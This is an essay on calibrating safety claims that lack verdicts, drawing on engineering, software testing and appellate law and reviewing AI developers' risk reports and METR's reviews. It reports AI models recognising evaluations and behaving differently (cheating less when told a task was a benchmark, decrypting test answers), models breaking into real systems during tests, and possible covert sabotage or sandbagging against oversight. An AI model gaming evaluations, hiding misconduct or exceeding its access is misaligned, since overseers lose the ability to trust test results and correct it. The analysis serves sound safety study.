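# What fields with rare, costly verdicts teach about calibrating untested AI safety claims

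## What makes a safety claim hard to calibrate?

A safety claim is a statement that something will not cause a given harm, or has only a small probability of causing it. Engineers make safety claims when they certify footbridges, and companies make them when they release artificial intelligence (AI) models after judging them very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Health ministries make them about their plans for the next pandemic. Appellate judges make a similar claim when they let a conviction stand. All of these people have to make their claims before there is evidence to settle the question, and often that evidence never comes.

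How far to trust a safety claim depends partly on the calibration of the person making it, which is how well their stated confidence matches results. About nine in ten of the claims that a well-calibrated person holds at 90% turn out true. Suppose a boiler inspector is 90% sure that each of 100 boilers will run for a year without a fault, and 60% sure of each of another 100. If 91 of the first group and 58 of the second do so, the inspector is well calibrated. If only 70 of the first group had lasted the year, the inspector would be overconfident, and a landlord who heard "90%" would do well to think "70%". Well-calibrated forecasts can still be of little use, though. An inspector who said 75% about every boiler would also be almost perfectly calibrated, since 149 of the 200 lasted, but those forecasts wouldn't help a landlord decide which boilers to replace.

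The landlord can correct 90 to 70 only because the outcome for every boiler is known within a year. Here, a verdict is any later event that shows whether a judgement was right. An untested claim is one that has had no verdict and that no practical test could settle. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two of its Claude models rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model's pursuit of ends, or use of means, that its developers did not intend and would reject) as "low rather than very low". A year without a catastrophe would fit either rating about equally well.

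### What counts as a verdict

In law, the usual verdict on a judge's decision is a reversal by a higher court, which is weak evidence that the judge was wrong. The higher court reads mostly the same papers and forms a second opinion, which prevails because of the court's rank. If the lower court were right on 80% of some class of yes-or-no questions and the higher court on 90%, with unrelated errors, they would disagree in 26 cases out of 100. The lower court would be wrong in 18 of those, but in the other eight, nearly a third of the reversals, the higher court would be overturning a correct decision.

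An affirmance is also an ambiguous verdict, because appellate courts often ask only whether the decision below was wrong enough to disturb. The reviewing judges may uphold a decision they would not have made themselves. Appealed cases are a skewed sample too, because losing parties choose what to appeal and the highest courts often choose what to hear. Law has some firmer verdicts, such as a DNA test that rules out the convicted person, but they are available in only a few kinds of case.

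When a bridge collapses under ordinary traffic, something in its design, construction or upkeep has failed, whatever the engineer's colleagues think of the calculations. Investigators still have to find the cause of a collapse. The builder may have left out reinforcement, or a storm may have exceeded the one the designer had to plan for under the building code, in which case the design judgement may have been sound. Codes also allow a small chance of failure, so one collapse among very many structures does not prove that the actual failure rate is higher than the code allows. The harder problem in engineering is interpreting the absence of failure. If a tower has stood for forty years without a severe earthquake, its record does not show whether it would withstand one.

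A pandemic plan gets its verdict from a pandemic, which may come only once in a planner's career and tests the plan against just one of the many diseases that might have come. Success can also be hard to see, because when a measure stops an outbreak early, the outbreak looks as though it would have stayed small anyway.

When verdicts are rare, track records are short, and we can learn little from a short record about how often someone is right, even if the record is perfect. Someone whose claims are true 95% of the time has a 36% chance of getting 20 out of 20 right (0.95^20). If 90% of their claims are true, the chance is still 12%.

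| True hit rate | Chance of 20 correct out of 20 | Unbroken run needed before that chance falls below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 14 |
| 90% | 12% | 29 |
| 95% | 36% | 59 |
| 99% | 82% | 299 |

Twenty straight successes are good evidence against a hit rate of 80% but poor evidence that the rate is as high as 99%. Supporting the 99% figure from results alone would take about 300 years at one verdict a year.

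### Where testing runs out

Testing can produce verdicts without the wait, but showing that failures are very rare takes a very large number of trials. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Three thousand trials without a failure support a claim that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000, but no stronger claim. Supporting a claim of one in a million takes about three million.

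Medical researchers rely on the rule because people are tempted to call a drug safe when nobody in a trial suffered a given side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for authors who pool such trials, recommends asking two questions about any report of zero events. The first is how many patients the researchers followed and for how long, and the second is how thoroughly they looked. The arithmetic covers only the first. The result is weaker than 3/n implies if the tester would miss half of the failures or if the trials do not resemble real use.

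Computer scientists met the limit in its most severe form when aircraft began to depend on software. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalled that their well-known 1993 paper, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, was prompted by a requirement for a failure probability of less than one in a billion per hour. The requirement is sensible because, as they noted in the 1993 paper, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years at that rate.

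In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to show by testing that a system meets a standard this strict. They assumed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, which implies an average of ten billion hours between failures. Running one copy until it failed would take more than 1.1 million years on average. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years, but they noted that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

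Butler and Finelli then ruled out shortcuts, such as removing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. Frequent bugs show up first, so each further gain takes more testing than the one before. For six experimental programs, they calculated that finding the last bug that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

The other shortcut is redundancy. Three teams write the same program separately, and the computer takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment cited by Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explained that some inputs are harder to handle correctly,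 so even careful programmers tend to make mistakes on the same ones.

The one exception is a system that receives a single input a day. If a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, the system would need only 1.3 years of testing to meet the same standard. Flight controls take ten or more inputs a second, so the exception did not apply to aviation.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by reasoning about degrees of belief. They argued that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run without failing for some time, say a thousand hours, should give even odds that it will run for as long again. Anyone who expects a million hours without failure after testing for a thousand must, in effect, have believed in the million before the test began.

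Such a belief would most naturally come from a good record with the same methods. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that after n successes in n projects, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Twenty successes give 21/22, or about 95%, which is far from the near-certainty that a one-in-a-billion standard requires. Even this assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and for software nobody had a convincing measure of resemblance. They concluded that combining a good record with a clean test raises confidence, but not dramatically. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industry's own rule-makers came to accept, in the international safety standard IEC 61508, that testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

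### When the argument itself may be wrong

When people can't test a safety claim, they rely on argument. A physicist calculates that an accelerator cannot destroy the Earth, or a developer reasons that a model lacks the skill to do great harm. Such arguments can produce extremely small probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a study of how courts should handle such risks, reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. But the chance of an error somewhere in the reasoning is far larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

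Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this worry into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The total risk is the risk if the safety argument is sound plus the risk if it is flawed, each weighted by the probability of that case. A safety report gives only the first risk. Suppose a report puts that risk at one in a million, the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the harm has a 1% chance of happening if it is. The sound case then contributes just under one in a million, and the flawed case contributes 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000. The total is about one in 10,000, roughly a hundred times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

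The example also shows where further work would help most. If the analysts refined their calculation until it gave one in a billion, the total would fall by about 1%, whereas halving the chance of a flaw would halve the total.

Ord and colleagues used journal retraction rates to check whether a 1% chance of serious error is too pessimistic. One statistical study estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many serious errors never lead to a retraction. Experts also make serious errors when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of four to eight megatons but got fifteen, because their model left out the contribution of one isotope of lithium.

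Their most telling example is the safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American accelerator. A key part of the report used an argument of around 30 steps to bound the chance of one feared disaster at two in a billion per year. If each step had even a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be 0.3%, far higher than two in a billion. The argument did contain a flaw. It counted the survival of the Earth and the stars as evidence of safety, although any observer would find that their planet had survived, whether the universe was safe or they had been lucky. Tegmark and Bostrom spotted this only after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, so the report's conclusion still held. Because many flawed arguments have true conclusions, the formula needs a separate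 figure for the chance of harm if the argument fails.

That figure is also the weak point of the method. Ord and colleagues conceded that hardly anyone knows what value to give it, and the 1% in the example above is a guess. They had a better answer to the objection that extra uncertainty might lower the risk estimate as easily as raise it. That might be true of a middling estimate, but an estimate already close to zero has almost no room to fall.

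A second, independent argument can shrink the doubt that remains after the first. The physicists who assessed black holes at the Large Hadron Collider gave three arguments in sequence, each meant to hold if the one before it failed. Experience with separately written programs suggests some caution, because analysts who share training and textbooks can make the same mistake. Two of their arguments may then reduce doubt little more than one would.

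### Testing a system that may recognise the test

Claims about the ordinary behaviour of a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, are among the easiest to calibrate anywhere. For these claims, AI developers are far better off than the aircraft engineers, because a model costs almost nothing to copy and answers in seconds. A developer can run thousands of trials in an afternoon to learn how often a model invents a reference or refuses a harmless request, and millions of users will soon supply more verdicts for free.

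Claims about catastrophic harm are harder to calibrate because developers cannot let a model attempt a real catastrophe to count how often it tries. They have to test it in staged scenarios, and the model may notice that a scenario is staged. The dangerous circumstances may also be rare, or arise only once a model has wide access to real systems.

Models' ability to notice when they are being tested is well established. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Each model's score was roughly the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*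 (2026) describes cases in which the model went further, working out which web-search test it was taking and decrypting the answers.

It is less clear whether recognising a safety test changes how a model behaves, and the evidence is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34% without it. Its predecessor barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice called it very tentative.

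Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found nearly the reverse in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its scores considerably, raising them when the stated purpose was correct and lowering them when it was false. A developer therefore cannot just mark test results down by a fixed amount, because tests may overstate or understate a model's safety.

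Suppose a model passes 3,000 safety trials but recognises 90% of them as tests, and only the other 300 resemble real use. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its failure rate then rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. In practice nobody can pick out those 300 with confidence, since models often recognise a test without mentioning it. cheema's LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) reports that Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how far those choices shifted, or in which direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue a judgement on a model's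 alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

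## What do AI developers claim today, and what do reviewers say?

Anthropic publishes its claims about catastrophic harm in risk reports, which assess the danger from its own models. The August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long and covers the models the company had on 15 July, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model, called Model 2, that it keeps for internal use. The report addresses misalignment in high-stakes settings, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The case on misalignment is the most formal and is a good example of how a developer defends an untested claim.

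### How Anthropic divides the risk

The misalignment argument is about a model that has real power inside an organisation and uses it in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen, including sabotaging safety research, poisoning the data that will train the model's successors, and undermining decisions within a major government. Honest mistakes and sloppy code don't count. The AI commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that this leaves out a good deal, because a model can do great damage incidentally while pursuing something else. Thezvi thinks this is mostly what happened in recent incidents at OpenAI.

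Anthropic classifies misalignment by whether the company knows about it and how widely it would appear. Known misalignment is misalignment the company has reason to think exists. Pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behaviour across many kinds of input, so training or testing should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only under conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. In a bridge, the equivalents might be a crack the inspector has already listed, weak concrete throughout the structure, and a joint that fails only in a hard frost.

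Anthropic treats the total risk as the sum of three contributions, one each for known, unknown pervasive and unknown context-dependent misalignment. Each contribution is a product:

P × H × U

P is the probability that this form of misalignment exists, H is the expected harm if it does and nobody intervenes, and U is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. If a form had a 2% chance of existing and safeguards would prevent three quarters of its harm, it would add 0.02 × 0.25 × H, or 0.5% of H, to the total.

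Five of Anthropic's eight numbered claims fill in the terms.

| Form of misalignment | Does it exist? | How much harm would it do? | Would safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Likely, by definition | Expected harm is "low" (Claim 2) | "Likely" (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | "Very unlikely" (Claim 3) | No separate claim | "Somewhat likely" (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Claim 4 covers this and the next question together | Expected harm is "low" (Claim 4) | "Likely" (Claim 5) |

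Anthropic's argument about pervasive misalignment depends almost entirely on its claim that such misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic does not separately claim that the harm would be small, and it is only mildly confident that safeguards would prevent that harm. thezvi rejects even that mild confidence. If a model were pervasively misaligned and nobody knew, the people responsible for noticing would already have failed, and there would be little reason to expect them to contain the damage.

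Claim 7 is that Anthropic's list of threats is good enough, and Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. thezvi finds the list useful but not sufficient. Anthropic chose the eight pathways and then worked out a defence for each, so its success against them is poor evidence that it could handle a ninth that nobody has thought of. thezvi also calls the formula an accounting identity, which is true by definition but helps only if someone can measure the terms.

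### What the grades mean

Anthropic's claims and supporting points describe likelihood as "very unlikely", "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely", "somewhat likely" or "likely", and amounts of risk as "low" or "very low". Anthropic doesn't put numbers on these terms. The misalignment argument has its own section of definitions, which thezvi goes through term by term. The section defines misalignment and what makes it coherent, pervasive, known, severe, high-stakes or unmitigated, among other things. No probability word appears in thezvi's account of the section.

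People can therefore agree with every word and still hold very different views of the risk. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1%, and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" to mean that safeguards would stop 70% of the harm. The expected harm from pervasive misalignment is then 0.3% of the full harm. Another reader might take the same phrases to mean 10% and 55%, which gives 4.5%, or fifteen times as much.

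Terms like "unlikely" also make it hard to check how Anthropic combines its evidence. For Claim 3, it judges severe pervasive misalignment "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments in which it tried to train misaligned models, "somewhat unlikely" to have come from the training these models received, and "unlikely" given the results of its alignment tests. It concludes from these four judgments that such misalignment is "very unlikely", which is reasonable only if the four lines of evidence are mostly independent.

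Grades like these also don't let anyone work out Anthropic's calibration. If the company had put "very unlikely" at 2%, outsiders could collect its 2% claims over the years and count how many failed. The count would be slow and incomplete, since many of the claims would never get a verdict. Without numbers, one failure is compatible with any of the grades, and nobody can say how many failures would be too many.

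### The claim beneath the others

Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight without leaving evidence. It does not appear in the formula, but most of the other claims depend on it.

The other claims rely heavily on what Anthropic has not seen. Its staff have seen models misbehave, but not in ways that looked like part of a hidden plan, so they think the harm from known misalignment is low. They have seen no severe pervasive misalignment in earlier models and infer that the current ones probably lack it too. They make a weaker version of the same inference about context-dependent misalignment. They also expect to catch harmful attempts in time. These claims are only as reliable as Claim 1, because a model that could hide its misconduct would leave the same clean record as one with nothing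 to hide.

According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false, and the first limitation it lists is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Suppose five claims each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors were unrelated, the chance of all five being wrong would be 1 in 100,000. But if all five fail whenever Claim 1 does, and Claim 1 has a 5% chance of being false, that chance is at least 1 in 20. Separately written programs show the same pattern when they fail on the same difficult inputs.

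Claim 1 rests largely on tests in which the models did poorly at concealing their reasoning or actions. thezvi objects that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise such a test and deliberately do poorly, but still thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now and expects it to become less so. thezvi also objects to Anthropic's argument that it would notice serious misbehaviour, because Anthropic did not notice that models under test had reached the real internet until trouble at OpenAI prompted it to look.

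Anthropic has changed how it builds its case. In the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Claim 1 was about prior expectations, based on experience with earlier models and on the incentives in training. By August, Claim 1 was about what the models can do, and experience with earlier models had become one supporting point under Claim 3.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic kept its rating of this kind of risk at "very low" through several reports while adding more qualifications. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic called the risk from a later model, Mythos Preview, "very low, but higher than for previous models". The company thought the risk had risen, but its scale had too few steps for the rating to change.

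In August Anthropic raised the rating to "low". According to thezvi, the company reasoned that its claims still implied a very low risk within the eight pathways, but chose the higher rating out of caution because it had become less certain. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, including a disclosure that three Claude models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. The two explanations are compatible, since such incidents are a good reason for a company to trust its own assurances less. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treated the new rating as real news, but the lapse in its headline as more serious.

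thezvi points out that Anthropic could hardly have chosen otherwise. Claim 8 puts the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment at "low", and a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. An overall rating of "very low" would therefore have contradicted the company's own argument. thezvi agrees with the new rating, mainly because there are so many ways for the whole model of the risk to be wrong.

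It is sensible to raise a rating because of uncertainty rather than wait for proof of danger. But a reader can't tell from the wording how much uncertainty raises the rating one step, or whether another incident of the same size would raise it again.

### What METR concluded, and what it could see

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an outside nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. The first review was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6.

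In May 2026 METR reviewed a different argument, Anthropic's case that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but rejected the argument for it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff because its older tests had become too easy to be informative. METR criticised the sample size, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if 16 randomly chosen staff had all given the same answer, the result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with about one in six of their colleagues disagreeing.

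METR also objected that Anthropic had asked whether the model could fully automate research, when AI could speed up research dangerously well before that. If METR had seen only the evidence in the original report, it would probably have disagreed with the rating. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. Anyone who checked only whether Anthropic's conclusion held up would have given the company full credit despite its weak reasoning.

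METR had much less to work with in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on the internal version of the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and the reviewers wrote that they had changed none of their conclusions because of the company's comments.

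The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards or its alignment training. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not sure that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples the company left out of the public version lowered their opinion of its monitoring.

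An agreement that depends on limited capabilities gets weaker with each new model. Anthropic lists as a limitation that dangerous capabilities or tendencies could change suddenly as models grow. If that happens, the October review will offer little reassurance about the next model, and the case will have to rest on the safeguards and training that the reviewers found less convincing.

METR had far better access for the work it published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews at Anthropic and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR still did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal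 systems or its unreleased models.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The threshold is meant to work as a trigger, an observation named in advance that obliges someone to take a stated action. Cotra describes its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must be a plausible cause of the increase.

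Anthropic's public and private accounts of how close its research was to doubling in speed differed slightly. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public version described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the overall speedup might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but it made the estimate sound further below two than it was.

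METR's own estimate was also close to two. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and was speaking for herself, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The same week, Anthropic said in its share offering prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

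A threshold of two is hard to apply when the measurement could be anywhere between one and three. thezvi also worries about the rule itself, because Anthropic had reworded this threshold before the August report, and companies under pressure to release a model will find reasons not to count a crossing. The number was still somewhat useful because outsiders could see how close 1.97 was to "not yet by a factor of 2", which nobody can do with "low" and "very low".

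Readers could only partly check the reasoning in METR's November assessment of Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR saw more for this assessment than for its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year, but it could publish less of the important evidence. The pilot's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, apart from exceptions it marked, no further redacted information was important to METR's conclusions.

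### Is METR independent enough?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access much like an employee's. He committed Anthropic to doing so and compared the arrangement to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered with an unqualified no.

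Gyges's most serious objection is about METR's personal ties to AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of these companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants' independence rules would probably require METR to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic. METR also has financial ties. It takes no cash from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models, which is the main thing they sell. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a funder whose main backers are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving meant the money for METR all along, but admits to having no proof.

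The remaining objections would apply even if METR had no ties to anyone. METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

METR's record partly answers the charge about ties. In May it said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. Since Gyges wrote, it has declined to attribute the low risk to the company's safeguards, and has reported that Anthropic may have crossed a threshold that the company said it had not reached. A reviewer that wanted to please Anthropic could have been kinder. But METR accepted the company's overall rating in all three reviews. A captured reviewer would do that, but so would an honest one if the ratings were right, and without a verdict on the ratings, nobody can tell from agreement alone which kind of reviewer METR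 is.

Review can also help without any formal power, because preparing records for a reviewer can make a developer look at them again. In July, Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident, found in transcripts that the first search had missed, and explains that the company came across those transcripts in August while gathering material for METR.

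None of this answers Gyges's point about authority. METR can publish its disagreement, subject to redaction, but it cannot delay a release or demand a document. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust did have the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not used it, according to thezvi.

### OpenAI's safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. Ideally, these would be full safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star". It doubted that anyone could yet make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation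 or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

The guidelines are more specific about who should challenge the safety case. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent report, which includes a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must reply to it. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is personally accountable for the safety case. If someone finds a new problem that could undermine the case, such as a security flaw, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect immediately. After a serious misalignment incident, OpenAI is to publish its investigators' findings.

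OpenAI's reviewers have a veto, which METR lacks. But they are all OpenAI employees, whose careers and shares depend on the company, so Gyges's objection about independence applies more strongly to them than to METR. The guidelines also call for access for auditors and for an internal oversight body, which would help only if those people were free to disagree in public.

OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. On 18 November it described its progress in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which follows a model through research, internal use and public release. By then it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model could move from one stage to the next. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company now trains its models without an internet connection and can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds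 of an order.

The 35-second claim is easy to calibrate. By the rule of three, 300 randomly timed stop orders without a late stop would put the failure rate below about 1%. How much a 35-second stop reduces the chance of a catastrophe is untested. It depends on whether someone would recognise the danger and give the order, and on how much harm a model could do first. A safety case has to argue explicitly for that reduction in risk, and a list of working safeguards is only part of the argument.

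The most recent proposal, which OpenAI made on 30 November, extends the idea to the whole industry. It calls for shared rules requiring developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before taking AI past each of a series of capability thresholds. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model. To judge when a model has reached a threshold, it suggests measuring how well the model predicts text, alongside other tests. OpenAI has not yet proposed where the first threshold should be or what evidence would be enough to pass.

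## How do appellate courts show how sure they are?

An appellate court decides whether a lower court made a mistake serious enough to change the result. Its judges usually work from the trial record and the lawyers' written arguments rather than hearing witnesses. They sometimes question the lawyers in person, and then affirm the decision, reverse it or send the case back. They usually give their reasons in a written opinion, which lower courts consult in similar cases.

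A lost video might one day settle a dispute about a fact, such as whether a driver ran a red light. But many appeals depend on questions of law, such as whether the word "vehicle" in a statute covers a bicycle, and no later experiment could show which answer was right. In *Judicial Opinions and Appellate Advocacy in Federal Courts*, Posner (2013) drew on thirty years as a federal appeals judge. He thought that judges could decide most appeals by applying known law to the facts, but that in a substantial fraction of the civil cases argued before his court, a mainstream judge could have written a respectable opinion for either side.

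Appellate judges routinely state how much they would have to doubt the lower court's answer to such a question before overturning it, but they rarely state how confident they are in their own answer.

### How much doubt is enough to reverse?

The standard of review determines how wrong a lower court must appear before an appellate court may reverse it. American federal courts mainly use three standards. They review questions of law *de novo*, or afresh, which means the appellate judges give no weight to the lower court's answer and replace it with their own if they disagree.

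Appellate courts review a trial judge's findings of fact for clear error. The Supreme Court defined this standard in 1948 and repeated the definition in 1985 in *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City, North Carolina*. Even a finding with some evidence behind it is clearly erroneous if the reviewing judges have "a definite and firm conviction that a mistake has been committed". If the trial judge's account is plausible in light of the whole record, they may not reverse the finding, even if they would have weighed the evidence differently.

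The third standard, abuse of discretion, covers judgement calls such as whether to postpone a trial or let the jury see a gruesome photograph. Appellate judges reverse if no reasonable judge could have made the choice, or if the trial judge applied the wrong legal rule.

Suppose three appellate judges each think it 65% likely that the trial judge made a mistake. If the mistake is one of law, they reverse. Reversing a finding of fact requires a firm conviction that it was wrong, and 65% is hardly that, so they affirm a finding that all three believe is probably mistaken. An affirmance is therefore ambiguous on its own, but readers can find the standard of review in the opinion and decide how much to discount the affirmance.

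The standards differ partly because trial and appellate judges are well placed to decide different things. The trial judge watched the witnesses testify, while the appellate judges have only a transcript. Having watched the witnesses doesn't help with a question of law, which several appellate judges with more time may answer better.

The choice of standard can decide a case. Veterans who claim disability benefits win if the evidence for and against them is in "approximate balance". In *Bufkin v. Collins* (2025), two veterans asked the Supreme Court to rule that reviewing judges must decide for themselves whether the evidence is balanced. The Court held that this is mostly a factual question, so judges review it only for clear error. A veteran can therefore lose even if the reviewing judges think the evidence is balanced, as long as the government's contrary view wasn't clearly wrong. Probable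 cause, the grounds police need for an arrest or search, also involves weighing evidence, but appellate courts review it *de novo*. According to Law Week Colorado, the Court treated it differently because probable cause is a constitutional standard and applying it takes substantial legal work.

### What percentages do judges put on proof?

Burdens of proof similarly set how sure a judge or jury must be of the facts at trial. Most civil claims require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not. Some more serious civil matters, such as ending a parent's rights over a child, require clear and convincing evidence. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Courts define these burdens in words that could correspond to a wide range of probabilities.

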